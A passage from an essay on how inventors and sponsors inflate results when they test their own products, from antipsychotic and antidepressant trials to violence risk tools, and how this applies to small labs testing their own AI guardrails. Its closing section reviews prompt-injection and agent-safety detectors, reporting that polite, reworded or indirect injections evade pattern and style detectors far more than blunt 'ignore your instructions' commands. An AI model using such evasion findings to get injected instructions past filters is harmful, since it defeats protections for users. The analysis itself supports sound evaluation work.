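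Two members of Heres's team read the full reports to look for causes, and the most concrete one they found was dosing. Research from the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without extra benefit. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some of its own trials, while several trials by rivals allowed up to 12 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although 20 mg worked best. Even perfect randomisation and blinding don't correct for a dose so low that the drug looks weak or so high that it looks unpleasant to take.

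The choice of patients can have the same effect. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when newer drugs were tested against it, so some patients in those trials may already have tried it without success. The reports seldom made clear whether the trials had excluded such patients.

Heres and colleagues stress that they cannot prove that any of this changed a result. That would require rerunning the trial without the suspect choice. The two readers also knew who had sponsored each trial and were looking for bias, which can lead readers to find more of it. Most of what they found was subtle, and they saw no attempt to mislead. Heres and colleagues suggest that a company ask its competitor to recommend the dose of the competitor's drug. A lab comparing guardrails could likewise ask each rival vendor how to configure its filter.

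### Choosing the outcome and the words

In a drug trial, doctors score symptoms on several scales and at several dates. When patients drop out, analysts can count only the scores recorded at each date or carry forward each dropout's last score. Authors can then choose which results to emphasize. If carrying scores forward shows no significant difference, they can present the other analysis in detail as the trial's finding. Heres and colleagues cite a trial of the drug sertindole as an example of this.

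Some trials aim only to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one, and the sponsor decides how much worse is acceptable. In two of the trials, a drug with just over 60% of the comparison drug's effect would have passed. A doctor who reads that two drugs are "equivalent" is unlikely to guess that the threshold was that low.

Bias can also enter when the results are written up. Reports of the antipsychotic trials often described results that favoured the sponsor in detail, but gave unfavourable ones a sentence at the end or left them out. Companies also presented one trial on several conference posters with different first authors, which can make it look like several independent studies. Cochrane's ratio of 0.83 for agreement between results and conclusions gives a rough measure of this slant. If the conclusions fitted the results in 90 of every 100 independent reports, they would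 do so in only about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones.

Occasionally the problem is plain misconduct. Sismondo describes a trial of the antidepressant citalopram in children, for which Forest Laboratories employees published conclusions about efficacy and safety that the data could not support. Outsiders could establish this only because a lawsuit had made internal documents public.

### What the regulator sees

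A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials of that drug to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency receives each trial's written plan, or protocol, before the trial starts, so the company cannot hide a failed trial from the FDA or switch the main outcome after seeing the data. FDA staff decide for themselves whether each trial succeeded, and the public can read their reviews of approved drugs.

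Doctors mostly read journals instead. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the two records for 12 antidepressants. In a follow-up with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) did the same for four newer ones, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The effect sizes in the table are the drug's average advantage over a placebo, in standard deviations of the symptom score.

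| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, according to the FDA | 38 | 15 |
| Positive and published as positive | 37 | 15 |
| Negative or questionable, according to the FDA | 36 | 15 |
| Negative and published as negative | 3 | 7 |
| Negative but published as positive | 11 | 2 |
| Negative and unpublished | 22 | 6 |
| Effect size in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
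| Effect size in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Of the 51 published trials of the older drugs, 48 (94%) appeared successful, while the FDA counted 38 successes (51%) in the full set of 74 trials. The drugs looked about a third more effective in the journals than they were in the full set.

Reducing every drug's reported benefit by the same percentage would not have corrected the exaggeration, which the 2008 paper puts at 11% to 69%, depending on the drug. The 2008 team could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the share of trials with unpublished results also varied, from none for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67% for bupropion.

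Reporting has improved. The share of negative trials that journals reported openly rose from 11% for the older drugs (4 of 37 trials, under the follow-up's slightly different count) to 47% for the newer ones. For the two newest drugs, journals published every trial with the same verdict the FDA had reached. New rules on public trial registration probably helped, but the follow-up covers only four drugs and cannot separate their effect from that of lawsuits and bad publicity.

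The FDA judged that two trials of desvenlafaxine, one of the newer drugs, had failed. The company's researchers published them as a single pooled analysis, using a different method for handling dropouts, and found a significant effect. Turner and colleagues pooled the same two trials using the original method and found no significant effect.

Vilazodone is the starkest case. Of the seven trials in the FDA's files, five failed, and journals published only the two that succeeded. The drug's effect size was 0.28 in the journals and 0.16 in the FDA's data. One defence is that three of the five failed trials used only doses of 20 mg or less, whereas both successful ones used 40 mg, so those three arguably tested a different treatment. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap between the journals and the FDA's data almost disappeared, both for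 vilazodone and for the newer drugs as a group.

But the FDA approves the doses that did well in the trials, so counting only those doses leaves out many of the failures. A lab that tried its filter at five thresholds and published only the best result could defend itself the same way.

The FDA's files show what happened in the company's trials, but the company still chose the patients and doses, and usually chose to compare the drug with a placebo. The two antidepressant studies also cover only trials run before approval. Turner and colleagues did not examine the many trials that companies run afterwards, partly to produce marketing material.

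### Are the innocent explanations enough?

Most highly cited trials with industry funding still favour the sponsor's treatment. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined 600 trials, of which 409 had industry funding. The conclusions favoured the sponsor's treatment in 364 of those 409 trials (89%). The share was 92% where industry was the only funder and 80% where it co-funded the trial.

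Siena and colleagues rightly say that this does not necessarily prove bias. Doctors cite trials of treatments that work, so a sample of highly cited trials will contain many successes regardless of who paid. The team also counted "no worse than the existing treatment" as favourable if the trial had set out to show that.

A company also has good reason to avoid testing drugs it expects to fail, since a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. If companies pay for trials of better drugs, sponsored trials will come out better even without bias. Sismondo argues that Cochrane's figures can only mean that industry funding biases results, since independent funders have no reason to lean consistently one way, but this argument doesn't account for how companies choose which drugs to test.

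*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) tests the effect of funding using trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics that compared the same drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, for example, paid for 14 trials of its drug Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. Effexor did better in only one of the three trials that had other funding.

Across the whole dataset, Oostrom found that a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved than when the same drug was tested against the same alternatives without its maker. It was also the best drug in its trial about 67% of the time when its maker was involved, compared with 39% when it was not. Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker alternatives, so comparisons that don't account for which drugs were tested are misleading. The results were similar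 in trials from after approval alone, so lucky early results are unlikely to explain the difference.

The other innocent explanation is that large firms often run better trials. Heres and colleagues praise the industry's randomisation, data management and auditing. The nine trials in their sample without company funding had as few as nine patients per group, and a trial that small can easily miss a real benefit. Bigger trials will therefore report more statistically significant benefits even if nobody is biased, which may account for some of Cochrane's 1.27.

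Better methods cannot fully explain why company-funded trials tend to favour the sponsor's drug. A larger trial measures a drug's benefit more precisely but does not increase the average benefit, and Oostrom's estimate barely changed after adjustments for trial size, length, dosage and the patients' characteristics. Better blinding should, if anything, reduce the sponsor's advantage. The 2009 pooled analysis left out unblinded trials because they tended to favour the sponsor's drug. Neither good drugs nor good methods can explain why two companies' trials of the same pair of drugs reach opposite conclusions about which is better.

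Researchers disagree about how sponsorship most affects trial results. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, most of the sponsorship effect disappeared. Oostrom also found no sign that sponsors had chosen doses or patients to suit their drugs. Siena and colleagues, citing earlier work, attribute the difference mainly to study design and interpretation, while Heres's team pointed to doses.

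Part of the disagreement comes from Oostrom's method. Comparing identical sets of drugs on a standard outcome deliberately removes the sponsor's choice of comparison drug and most of its choice of outcome. The data also leave out some details that worried Heres's team, such as whether patients had already taken the comparison drug without success. There is good evidence that unpublished trials and weak comparison drugs both matter, and weaker evidence that doses do. Oostrom also found a smaller effect among preregistered trials, as one would expect if much of it comes from trials going unpublished.

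### How far this applies to a small AI lab

A lab that tests its own guardrail, like the four-person lab in the earlier example, could use most of these routes. Cochrane's finding about quality checklists also applies. An outsider can confirm that the labels in the lab's published test are sensible and the arithmetic is correct, but that is the part of the process where drug sponsors do at least as well as anyone else.

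The figure of 1.27 does not apply to guardrails, though. It comes from comparing sponsored trials with independent trials of similar products, and many guardrails have had no independent test, so nobody can calculate a sponsorship effect for them. It is also unclear whether the effect would be larger or smaller. Oostrom found a larger effect for drugs with larger markets and for more novel drugs. A small lab typically has a tiny market, which would suggest a smaller effect, and a novel product, which would suggest a larger one.

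The biggest difference between drug companies and guardrail vendors is regulation. A drug company has to show the FDA its failed trials even if it never publishes them, which is how Turner and colleagues could count them. No agency routinely receives a guardrail vendor's test plans in advance or a list of the tests that went badly. Turner and colleagues note that drug companies could once report selectively without fear of detection. Vendors of AI tools are largely in that position now, so the way trials of older antidepressants were reported is probably a better guide to their claims than the reporting on newer ones.

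Software tests cost little, so vendors can run many in private, but outsiders can run them too. Repeating a drug trial to check it means recruiting hundreds of new patients and waiting months or years for results. By contrast, anyone with access to a filter and a fresh set of attack prompts can test the filter in an afternoon.

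## Fields where inventors test their own methods

Drug trials are an imperfect guide to the claims of a small AI lab, which often has no sponsor and mostly stands to lose the builder's reputation and a year or two of work if a test goes badly. Fields where people invent a method, test it themselves and publish the result are a closer comparison. The gap between inventors' results and other people's is called the author effect. Researchers have measured it for tools that predict violence, software that cleans up genetic data, talking therapies and school programmes.

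### Predicting who will be violent

Prisons and psychiatric hospitals use violence risk tools to help decide whom to detain and whom to release. Some tools add up points for a fixed list of factors. Others give a clinician a list of factors to consider before judging a person to be at low, moderate or high risk. The tools' designers can earn money by selling manuals, running training courses and testifying as expert witnesses, and a tool that predicts well also helps their careers.

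Like a guardrail, these tools flag some cases and clear others, and they can be wrong in both directions. A 2013 meta-analysis measured the accuracy of nine widely used tools with the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines both kinds of error. It is the odds that a tool flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who does not. A tool that does no better than chance scores 1. The counts below, for 1,000 people who later offend and 1,000 who don't, are invented to roughly match the two ratios that the meta-analysis found.

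| Who ran the study | Offenders flagged | Offenders missed | Others flagged | Others cleared | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's designers | 806 | 194 | 400 | 600 | (806/194) ÷ (400/600) = 6.2 |
| Other researchers | 672 | 328 | 400 | 600 | (672/328) ÷ (400/600) = 3.1 |

The false alarm rate is 40% in both rows, while the detection rate drops from about 81% to 67%. The four-person lab's filter caught 97% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%. Halving its diagnostic odds ratio, the same proportional drop, would lower its detection rate only to about 94%, but it would then miss nearly twice as many attacks.

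The meta-analysis covered 104 samples with 30,165 people, about 31% of whom offended during an average follow-up of four and a half years. The exact ratios were 6.22 in the designers' studies (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) and 3.08 in independent ones (2.45 to 3.88). In 25 of the studies, at least one author had designed or translated the tool. None of the 25 disclosed this in a conflict of interest statement, although six of the 16 journals involved asked authors for such disclosures. Some authors may have disclosed it to a journal that didn't print it.

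Only 12 of the 104 samples behind the twofold difference came from designers. Three of the nine tools had no designers' samples but supplied 37 of the 92 independent ones, so the comparison is partly between different tools. One of those three was originally a measure of personality. Splitting the tools by type still left a gap in each group (5.38 against 2.56 for fixed scoring, 8.60 against 5.07 for guided judgement), but neither gap was statistically significant. The author effect appeared when the reviewers counted people at moderate or high risk as flagged, but there was no clear evidence of it when they counted only those at high risk.

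Some designers have disputed that the effect exists. A review of three tools had found that scores correlated more strongly with later offending in studies by the tools' designers (0.37) than in other studies (0.28). Harris, Rice and Quinsey, who had helped design two of the three tools, re-examined the research on their own tools. They added unpublished studies, removed overlapping samples and found similar accuracy whoever had run the study, though they reported no statistical test of the difference. A master's thesis supervised by the designers of other risk tools also found no effect.

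The researchers who found no author effect had a stake in finding none, or had supervisors who did, though that doesn't make them wrong. Adding unpublished studies was an improvement, because an author effect could come entirely from designers not publishing their bad results. The 2013 meta-analysis also included unpublished work and found a significant effect only in journal articles, but only two of the designers' samples came from outside journals.

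### Why every new method wins

The problem is familiar to people who develop software for analysing data. The blog post *The self-assessment trap* (Simply Statistics, 2011) describes a series of talks on programs that work out where short fragments of DNA belong in a genome. Every speaker showed a table that ranked the speaker's own program first and another program, Bowtie, second. The blogger concluded only that Bowtie was the best. This was a sensible reading, since the speakers had much less of a stake in which program came second than in which came first.

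*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea quantitatively, using methods for cleaning up raw data from a chip that detects chemical marks at about 450,000 places in human DNA. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and most papers that introduce a new one compare it with older ones.

Suppose a paper introduces method B and reports that it beats the older method A. Another team later introduces method C and tests it against both. That team wants C to win but has no reason to care whether A beats B, so its paper also contains a neutral comparison of A and B, meaning one made by people who developed neither. Buchka and colleagues collected pairs of methods that appeared both in the paper introducing the newer one and in at least one later neutral paper. They counted how often the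 newer method performed better, counting each tie as half a win.

| | Newer method wins in the paper introducing it | Newer method wins in later neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ranking in each paper | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate tests within papers | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

New methods should be better than old ones on average, which can explain why they won more than half of the neutral comparisons. Progress can't explain why they won much more often when their inventors ran the test, because both sets of comparisons covered the same pairs of methods. Measured from the 50% that equally good methods would score, only about a third of the newer methods' apparent advantage remained in the neutral comparisons.

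The study on violence risk tools had no such control, so this one is more convincing about the cause, but it has its own weaknesses. The person who extracted the results knew which papers introduced a new method and expected those papers to be too favourable to it. Many results were in graphs that took some judgement to read. The count ignores how much better one method did than another. The same methods and papers also appear in many comparisons, so Buchka and colleagues could not calculate confidence intervals, and they call the study illustrative.

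The lower row of the table reflects well on inventors, who reported that their own method lost about one in six of the separate tests. Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, who wrote about the self-assessment trap in 2011 while at IBM, observed that most methods fail to come first on every measure once a paper uses more than two. A vendor who reports only one measure therefore makes it harder for readers to see where its method falls short.

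### How honest people get there

Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, examined 55 papers that compared methods for sorting data into categories, which is also what a guardrail does. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none concluded that its method was worse than existing ones. The other 12 only compared existing methods, and five of them named no clear winner.

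Part of this is publication bias. Researchers drop most ideas that don't work, and journals have little interest in a new method that performs worse than existing ones. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams that all try the same promising but useless idea. Eight get disappointing results and move on. One gets a good result by luck, and another adjusts the method until it does well on the data at hand. These two teams publish, and neither would consider what it did cheating.

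Adjusting the method is the hardest part to avoid, because it is also how people develop software. An inventor who does this ends up with a method that fits the development data better than it will fit other data. The same happens when a lab patches its filter and retests it on the same prompts. Most of the 43 papers reported several variants of the new method, and there were probably more that went unreported.

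Inventors also look harder for mistakes when their own method scores badly than when a rival's does. Suppose the four-person lab runs a rival's filter and finds that it catches 60% of attacks. The result is believable, so the lab records it. If the lab's own filter scored 60%, the team would assume that something had broken. They might investigate and find that the test program had been cutting off long prompts, and the corrected score might be 90%. The correction is legitimate, but the lab never checked whether the same fault had lowered the rival's score.

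*Putting benchmarks in their rightful place* (Peters, Brenner and colleagues, 2018), an editorial in a computational biology journal, warns that subconscious bias may persist even when authors deliberately keep the test separate from the development of the tool. The journal created a category of article for benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing tools. It asks authors to leave out any tool they built alongside the benchmark, because such tools are "essentially guaranteed to perform well".

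Boulesteix and colleagues set three conditions for a neutral comparison. The comparison must be the main purpose of the paper, the authors must be reasonably neutral, and they must choose the methods, data and measures rationally. Authors can be reasonably neutral without being completely detached. Someone who has used several of the methods while advising clients would qualify more easily than someone who published a rival method six months ago.

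Neutral comparisons can still be wrong. The papers in the 2013 survey typically used about five data sets, which is few when a method's ranking can change from one data set to the next. Reading only the results for other people's methods works well for Bowtie, but it assumes that the inventor ran all of those methods with equal care. Boulesteix and colleagues suspect that inventors give competing methods too little attention for them to perform at their best.

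### Therapists and teachers

Psychologists call the same problem researcher allegiance, meaning a researcher's belief that a particular therapy is best. In *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) examined 30 Cochrane meta-analyses covering 240 trials. Within each meta-analysis, they compared trials that had an allegiant author, such as someone who had developed the therapy or trained the therapists, with trials that had none.

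The relative odds ratio was 1.31 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66), which means that the therapy's odds ratio was 31% higher in trials by allegiant researchers than in trials by neutral ones. For example, if 40 of 100 patients recover without therapy and neutral researchers' trials suggest that 57 would recover with it, allegiant researchers' trials would suggest about 64.

Results varied widely around that average. The allegiant trials had the larger effect in 18 of the 30 meta-analyses and the smaller effect in the other 12. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the most studied type, the ratio was 1.07, which could easily be due to chance. It was 2.39 where the researcher had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, though that figure rests on six comparisons and has a wide margin of error (1.15 to 4.99). Dragioti and colleagues mention earlier research in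 which allegiance mattered more in the early years of cognitive therapy than later. If this pattern is general, readers have more reason to doubt claims about AI safety tools, since nearly all of these tools are new.

Nine more meta-analyses would have qualified, but every trial in them had an author with an allegiance to the method being tested, so there were no independent trials for comparison. Many guardrails also have no independent tests to compare with their developers' results.

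Evaluations of school programmes show a similar pattern. *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization* (Gaffney, Ttofi and Farrington, 2021) reviewed 100 evaluations of anti-bullying programmes. Evaluations with a high risk of conflict of interest had an average odds ratio of 1.33 for reducing bullying, against 1.12 for those with a low risk. If 20 of every 100 pupils would otherwise bully others, the first figure means about four fewer bullies and the second about two fewer. The gap was about the same for being bullied (1.32 against 1.13). Under the statistical model that gave these figures, the low-risk evaluations did not clearly show that the programmes worked, although they did under the review's other model.

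According to the critique *The Campbell Collaboration's systematic review of school-based anti-bullying interventions does not meet mandatory methodological standards*, neither the review's abstract nor its discussion of limitations mentions the risk of bias in the included studies. Most readers of the review would therefore have missed this risk.

Inventors can also choose a study design that favours their programme. The largest effects in the bullying review came from studies that compared pupils with pupils of the same age at the same school before the programme began. Dan Olweus introduced this design to evaluate his own programme, and Gaffney and colleagues note that tests of the programme with other designs found smaller effects. They also suggest that the programme may suit Norway, where Olweus developed it, better than the United States, which could explain some of the differences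 without bias.

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence for education programmes generally. It compares different studies of the same programme from a large American database of education research, much as Buchka and colleagues compared the same pairs of methods. Effects were 1.7 times as large when the developer had run or paid for the study. This figure combines the author effect with the sponsorship effect, because it includes studies where the developer hired an outside evaluator.

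Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing studies. An independent researcher usually has a grant from a government or foundation that expects a report whatever the results, while a developer can choose not to release one. Wolf told The Hechinger Report, in *The dark side of education research*, that fraud probably occurred in some cases but wasn't the general explanation. Developers believe in their products, Wolf said, and want a study that shows those products at their best.

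A review of 645 studies by Cheung and Slavin found effects about twice as large on tests the experimenters had made as on independent tests (abstract in Best Evidence Encyclopedia, *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes*, 2021). The experimenters' tests may cover material that only the pupils in the programme have studied.

Not every review finds a clear difference. A review of family programmes by Eisner and Humphreys, cited in the parenting trial *Effectiveness of a universal health-promoting parenting program*, found larger effects when evaluators had a likely conflict of interest, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *School‐Based Interventions for Reducing Disciplinary School Exclusion*, a review of 52 trials, the effect was smallest, and close to zero, when evaluators had no part in designing or delivering the programme.

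### Skill or bias?

Inventors can reasonably reply that they are better at using what they invented. The designers of a risk tool know how to train the people who fill it in, and they tend to use it on the kind of patient it was made for. In the 2013 meta-analysis, nine of the designers' 12 samples concerned violent offending specifically, compared with fewer than half of the independent samples. A therapy's developer will notice when a therapist departs from the manual. Some psychologists therefore argue that adjusting results for allegiance would remove a real difference in the quality of treatment.

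Dragioti and colleagues found no allegiance effect in therapy trials that checked whether therapists had delivered the therapy as intended (a ratio of 0.99), and a ratio of 1.54 in trials that didn't check. They take this as a sign of bias. Skill alone could also explain it, since checking would bring other people's therapists up to the inventor's standard. Or perhaps researchers who check on their therapists are more careful about everything else, which would leave less room for bias.

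The violence risk studies don't settle the matter either. Differences in rater training did not account for the author effect, but only about a third of the samples had any report of rater training.

Skill in running the methods might explain some of what Buchka and colleagues found. If newer methods are more complicated than older ones, a neutral team that runs both without much care will hurt the newer method's results more.

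Other findings are much harder to attribute to skill. Skill doesn't explain why disappointing reports stay unpublished. It is also a poor explanation for effects that double when the experimenters write the exam, because a programme that is taught unusually well should raise scores on independent exams too. Wolf and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that developers had simply tested better programmes. Both skill and bias probably contribute, but nobody has measured how much each does.

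Most hospitals, schools and companies will have to use a tool without its designers, so the independent figure is the better forecast for a buyer. This is true even if the designers got better results because they are more skilful, in which case their figure correctly describes what the tool does in their hands. The reason for the difference matters more to someone deciding what to do about a poor result, because better training can help if the designers' results came from skill, but not if those results were never real.

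Separating inventors' skill with a tool from their influence over the test requires a study in which they apply the tool but don't control the test. For a violence risk tool, an outside team could collect the files of several hundred patients released years ago and remove any sign of what happened next. The designers and a group of ordinary clinicians would each rate every file. The outside team would then compare both sets of ratings with criminal records, using a preregistered analysis, and publish the result whatever it was. If the designers' ratings predicted violence better, the difference would reflect their skill. If the two groups did equally well, the advantage in the designers' published studies must come from something else, such as the choice of patients, the analysis or the decision to publish.

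The same design would work for a guardrail and would cost far less. Suppose the vendor and a customer each set up the filter, both at a false alarm rate of 1%, and each version faces both the vendor's own test prompts and a held-out set written by an outsider. The detection rates might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Vendor's prompts | Outsider's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor sets up the filter | 97% | 90% |
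| Customer sets up the filter | 95% | 88% |

Here the vendor's skill accounts for two percentage points and its choice of prompts for seven. Some of those seven points could come from an unintended difference in difficulty, so it would be better to have several outsiders write prompts.

Skill probably matters less for guardrails than for therapies, because a vendor can give customers its settings file, whereas a therapist can't pass on years of experience with a manual. A customer who runs the same version of a filter with the same settings on the same prompts should get nearly the same scores as the vendor. If an outsider using the vendor's settings gets a much lower detection rate on new attacks, the vendor can't blame the outsider's lack of skill.

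## How small labs and vendors test their own AI safety tools

Some people who build AI safety tools know that their own tests tend to make the tools look better than they are, and have tried to correct for this. In 2026, four small projects described their attempts in enough detail for outsiders to judge how well they worked.

AgentTrust is Yang's rule-based tool for screening the actions of AI agents. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes prompt-shield, a free tool that looks for prompt injection, which is when an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model will read, such as an email. *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) presents a language model that grades how safely chatbots reply to vulnerable users. Keeman and Keeman work at Keido Labs, a small research lab in Liverpool. A fourth project, Failure First, studies how AI systems fail and has published a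 scale for scoring the independence of AI safety organisations, including itself.

| | AgentTrust | prompt-shield | aipsy-judge | Failure First's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built and published it | One researcher | One researcher | Keido Labs | Failure First |
| Wrote the test | The same researcher | The same researcher, plus outside benchmarks | Keido Labs | Failure First |
| Set the right answers | The same researcher | The same researcher, except on outside benchmarks | Keido Labs, using commercial models and its own psychologist | Failure First |
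| Disclosed | Tool and test have the same author | The author knew what the detectors measure when writing the first test | The psychologist helped design the test | It scored itself |
| Remedy | Separated rules, a second test set, open data | Outside benchmarks, a second test set, attacks aimed at its own detectors | Paying its own costs, a promised study with more raters | Publishing its own score and the reasons for it |

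Yang calls it "a common pitfall" for the same people to develop a tool and its benchmark, but doesn't count how often this happens in AI safety papers. Four examples are also too few to show how common it is.

### Writing a second test

AgentTrust's 300 main test cases contain made-up web addresses such as evil.com, and four of the tool's rules recognise such addresses. Yang keeps these rules out of the version that users install. The tool gives the right verdict on 97% of the cases with these rules and 95% without them. Yang treats the 95% figure as the main result.

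Many of the other rules probably have a milder form of the same problem, because Yang used the 300 cases to develop them. A version with 22 rules got 44% of the cases right, and the next version, with 68 rules, got 94%. The 95% therefore mostly measures how well the tool handles cases Yang had already seen.

The second set, of 630 cases, was meant to fix this, and the paper calls it "independent". But Yang, who built the tool, wrote this set too, so it is independent only of the first set. Yang wrote it after freezing the rules, so the first run was a proper held-out test. The paper doesn't report the score from that run, only the 96.7% that AgentTrust scored after Yang had patched the rules. Since the code is public, an outsider could probably recover the missing score by running an older version.

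Even the 96.7% is uncertain. Two later tables give 95.4% for the same set without explaining the difference, and the breakdown printed next to the 96.7% (about 99% of safe actions, 96% of moderately risky ones and 93% of dangerous ones) works out to about 95%. The four special rules may explain this small discrepancy, as they did the gap on the first set, but a referee would have asked about it.

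One of prompt-shield's detectors looks for a sudden change of writing style within a document, which may mean an attacker has inserted a passage. To test it, Munirathinam generated 80 documents, 30 of which contained blunt commands, often in capitals, in the middle of calm business prose. With the style detector on, prompt-shield caught all 30 and raised no false alarms. Munirathinam later wrote 50 more documents, with 30 attacks that imitated the polite tone of the surrounding text. The style detector, running alone, caught none of these attacks.

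The builder's paper mistakenly presents this as a fall from a perfect score to zero, which makes the tool look worse than it is. The perfect score came from the style detector and prompt-shield's older rules together, and the older rules had caught 24 of the 30 attacks on their own. It is fairer to compare the combined detectors' results, which were 30 of 30 on the first set and 22 of 30 on the second.

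Munirathinam argues that the second test set is fairer because its author did not design it around the detectors' settings. But Munirathinam also explains that the new attacks avoid the capital letters that the style detector had been tuned to catch. Inside knowledge of the tool therefore shaped both test sets, making the first easier for it and the second harder.

A builder who wants to break their own tool can write a much harder test than a stranger could. Munirathinam did this again with another detector, which uses a list of synonyms to compare texts with known attacks. It caught 19 of 20 ordinary attacks but none of the 20 that Munirathinam had reworded to avoid every word on the list. These bad results are more believable than the good ones because a builder has little reason to want them, although they do support Munirathinam's argument for running many detectors together.

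### Borrowing other people's tests

In an earlier revision, Munirathinam had run prompt-shield on three benchmarks by other researchers, none of which had played any part in its design.

| Test | Detectors in use | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Munirathinam's first set | Older rules | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Liu and colleagues' attack templates | Older rules | 128 of 200 (64%) |
| Garak | Older rules | 3,294 of 5,968 (55%) |
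| InjecAgent | Older rules | 1,796 of 2,108 (85%) |

The totals don't show how much detection varied by type of attack. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly tell the model to ignore its instructions, but only about 37% of subtle indirect ones, where the hidden instruction looks like a normal request. The same rules had caught 80% on Munirathinam's own documents. Much of that gap comes from the style of the attacks, since blunt commands are easier to spot. But the builder chose that style, and readers couldn't tell from the 80% figure alone how much the result depended on it.

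Munirathinam concludes that pattern matching can catch at most about 35% to 45% of subtle indirect attacks, and attributes this limit to the attacks rather than to a bug in prompt-shield. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Prompt-shield caught about 40% of Liu's templates and 39% of InjecAgent, but 12% to 32% of the relevant part of Garak, which is below the supposed range. All three figures also come from one set of rules, so they can't show what a better set would catch. Munirathinam points out that Liu and colleagues had found a similar gap. Still, as the builder of a tool that misses most subtle attacks, Munirathinam has an obvious reason to prefer an explanation that applies to every such tool.

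The tests on outside benchmarks also left out most of what is new in prompt-shield. Munirathinam switched off the style and synonym detectors, which are the paper's main subject, and a trained classifier. There are some good reasons for this, such as that the style detector ignores texts of fewer than about 100 words and a typical InjecAgent text has about 20. But Munirathinam also argues that the extra runs weren't worth doing because the likely result was already known. A full run on the paper's other public datasets takes about four minutes, so measuring the result would have been better than predicting it.

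One of those datasets, a public collection of 60 attacks, does test the synonym detector. The older rules caught one attack, and adding the synonym detector raised that to 14. That is a real improvement, but the detection rate is still much lower than any the whole prompt-shield tool scored on its author's documents.

### Setting the right answers

Yang labelled AgentTrust's 300 main cases using written guidelines, which raise the risk level of any action that touches certain files containing passwords. The tool's rules cover several of the same files. If Yang had overlooked a type of password file, the labels and the tool's rules would both miss it, and the score would stay high. Yang recommends that outsiders label a sample of the cases and predicts how closely they would agree, but reports no such study.

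The answer key for aipsy-judge took much more work. Keeman and Keeman collected 3,000 chatbot replies to scripted users, some of them in crisis. Three commercial models then scored every reply on scales such as empathy and crisis handling, and they often disagreed. The lab's psychologist, who had helped design the test, rated a sample of the replies, and the lab used 173 of these ratings to decide how much each model's scores should count. On empathy, the score from Anthropic's Claude counts for 60%, OpenAI's GPT for 25% and Google's Gemini for 15%. Keido Labs then trained an open model to reproduce the weighted scores.

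Training raised the new judge's agreement with the key from 0.64 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. Keeman and Keeman claim in the abstract that the new judge "grades more faithfully than any single frontier judge", but by the paper's own figures, two of the three commercial models did better. GPT and Claude both scored about 0.82 against the key, while Gemini scored 0.59. Keeman and Keeman argue that the commercial models have an unfair advantage because the key is a blend of their scores. That is true, but it also means the key can't show that the new judge is better than the commercial models.

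It is also hard to tell how well the new judge would do on unfamiliar replies. The 0.75 covers all 3,000 replies, and the lab seems to have trained the judge on most of them. The training excluded the 173 replies the psychologist rated, but the paper doesn't report how well the finished judge agrees with the psychologist on them. Even that comparison would be an imperfect test, because the same ratings had already influenced the key.

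Keeman and Keeman are open about much of this. They describe their results as "directional", report two scales on which training made the model slightly worse, and promise a study with several human raters.

### Testing the competition

Builders who compare their tools with others also decide how to set up the others. Yang ran NeMo Guardrails, a free toolkit from Nvidia, on the 300 cases and found that it wrongly flagged 96% of the safe actions, compared with about 2% for AgentTrust. Yang attributes the high rate to NeMo being designed for chatbots and says poor tuning was not the cause.

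The paper contains some evidence against that explanation. NeMo relies on a separate language model to make its decisions, and Yang connected it to DeepSeek-V3 with a custom prompt. When Yang gave DeepSeek-V3 a short prompt without NeMo, it flagged only 7.5% of the safe actions. So the custom prompt or the way Yang connected NeMo may have caused most of the false alarms, and someone who knew NeMo well might have fixed them.

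As of the latest revision, Munirathinam had not rerun the program that compares prompt-shield with four rival detectors with the new detectors switched on. The rerun was planned for that revision but has been postponed to the next one.

Keeman and Keeman offer a replacement for the commercial models, which gave them a reason to find fault with those models. On a scale from 0 to 5, Gemini scored replies written by Google's own chatbot 0.99 points higher than the other two models did, and Keeman and Keeman accuse it of favouritism. But the paper's averages imply that Gemini also scored other companies' replies about 0.56 points higher, so only about 0.43 of the 0.99 looks like favouritism.

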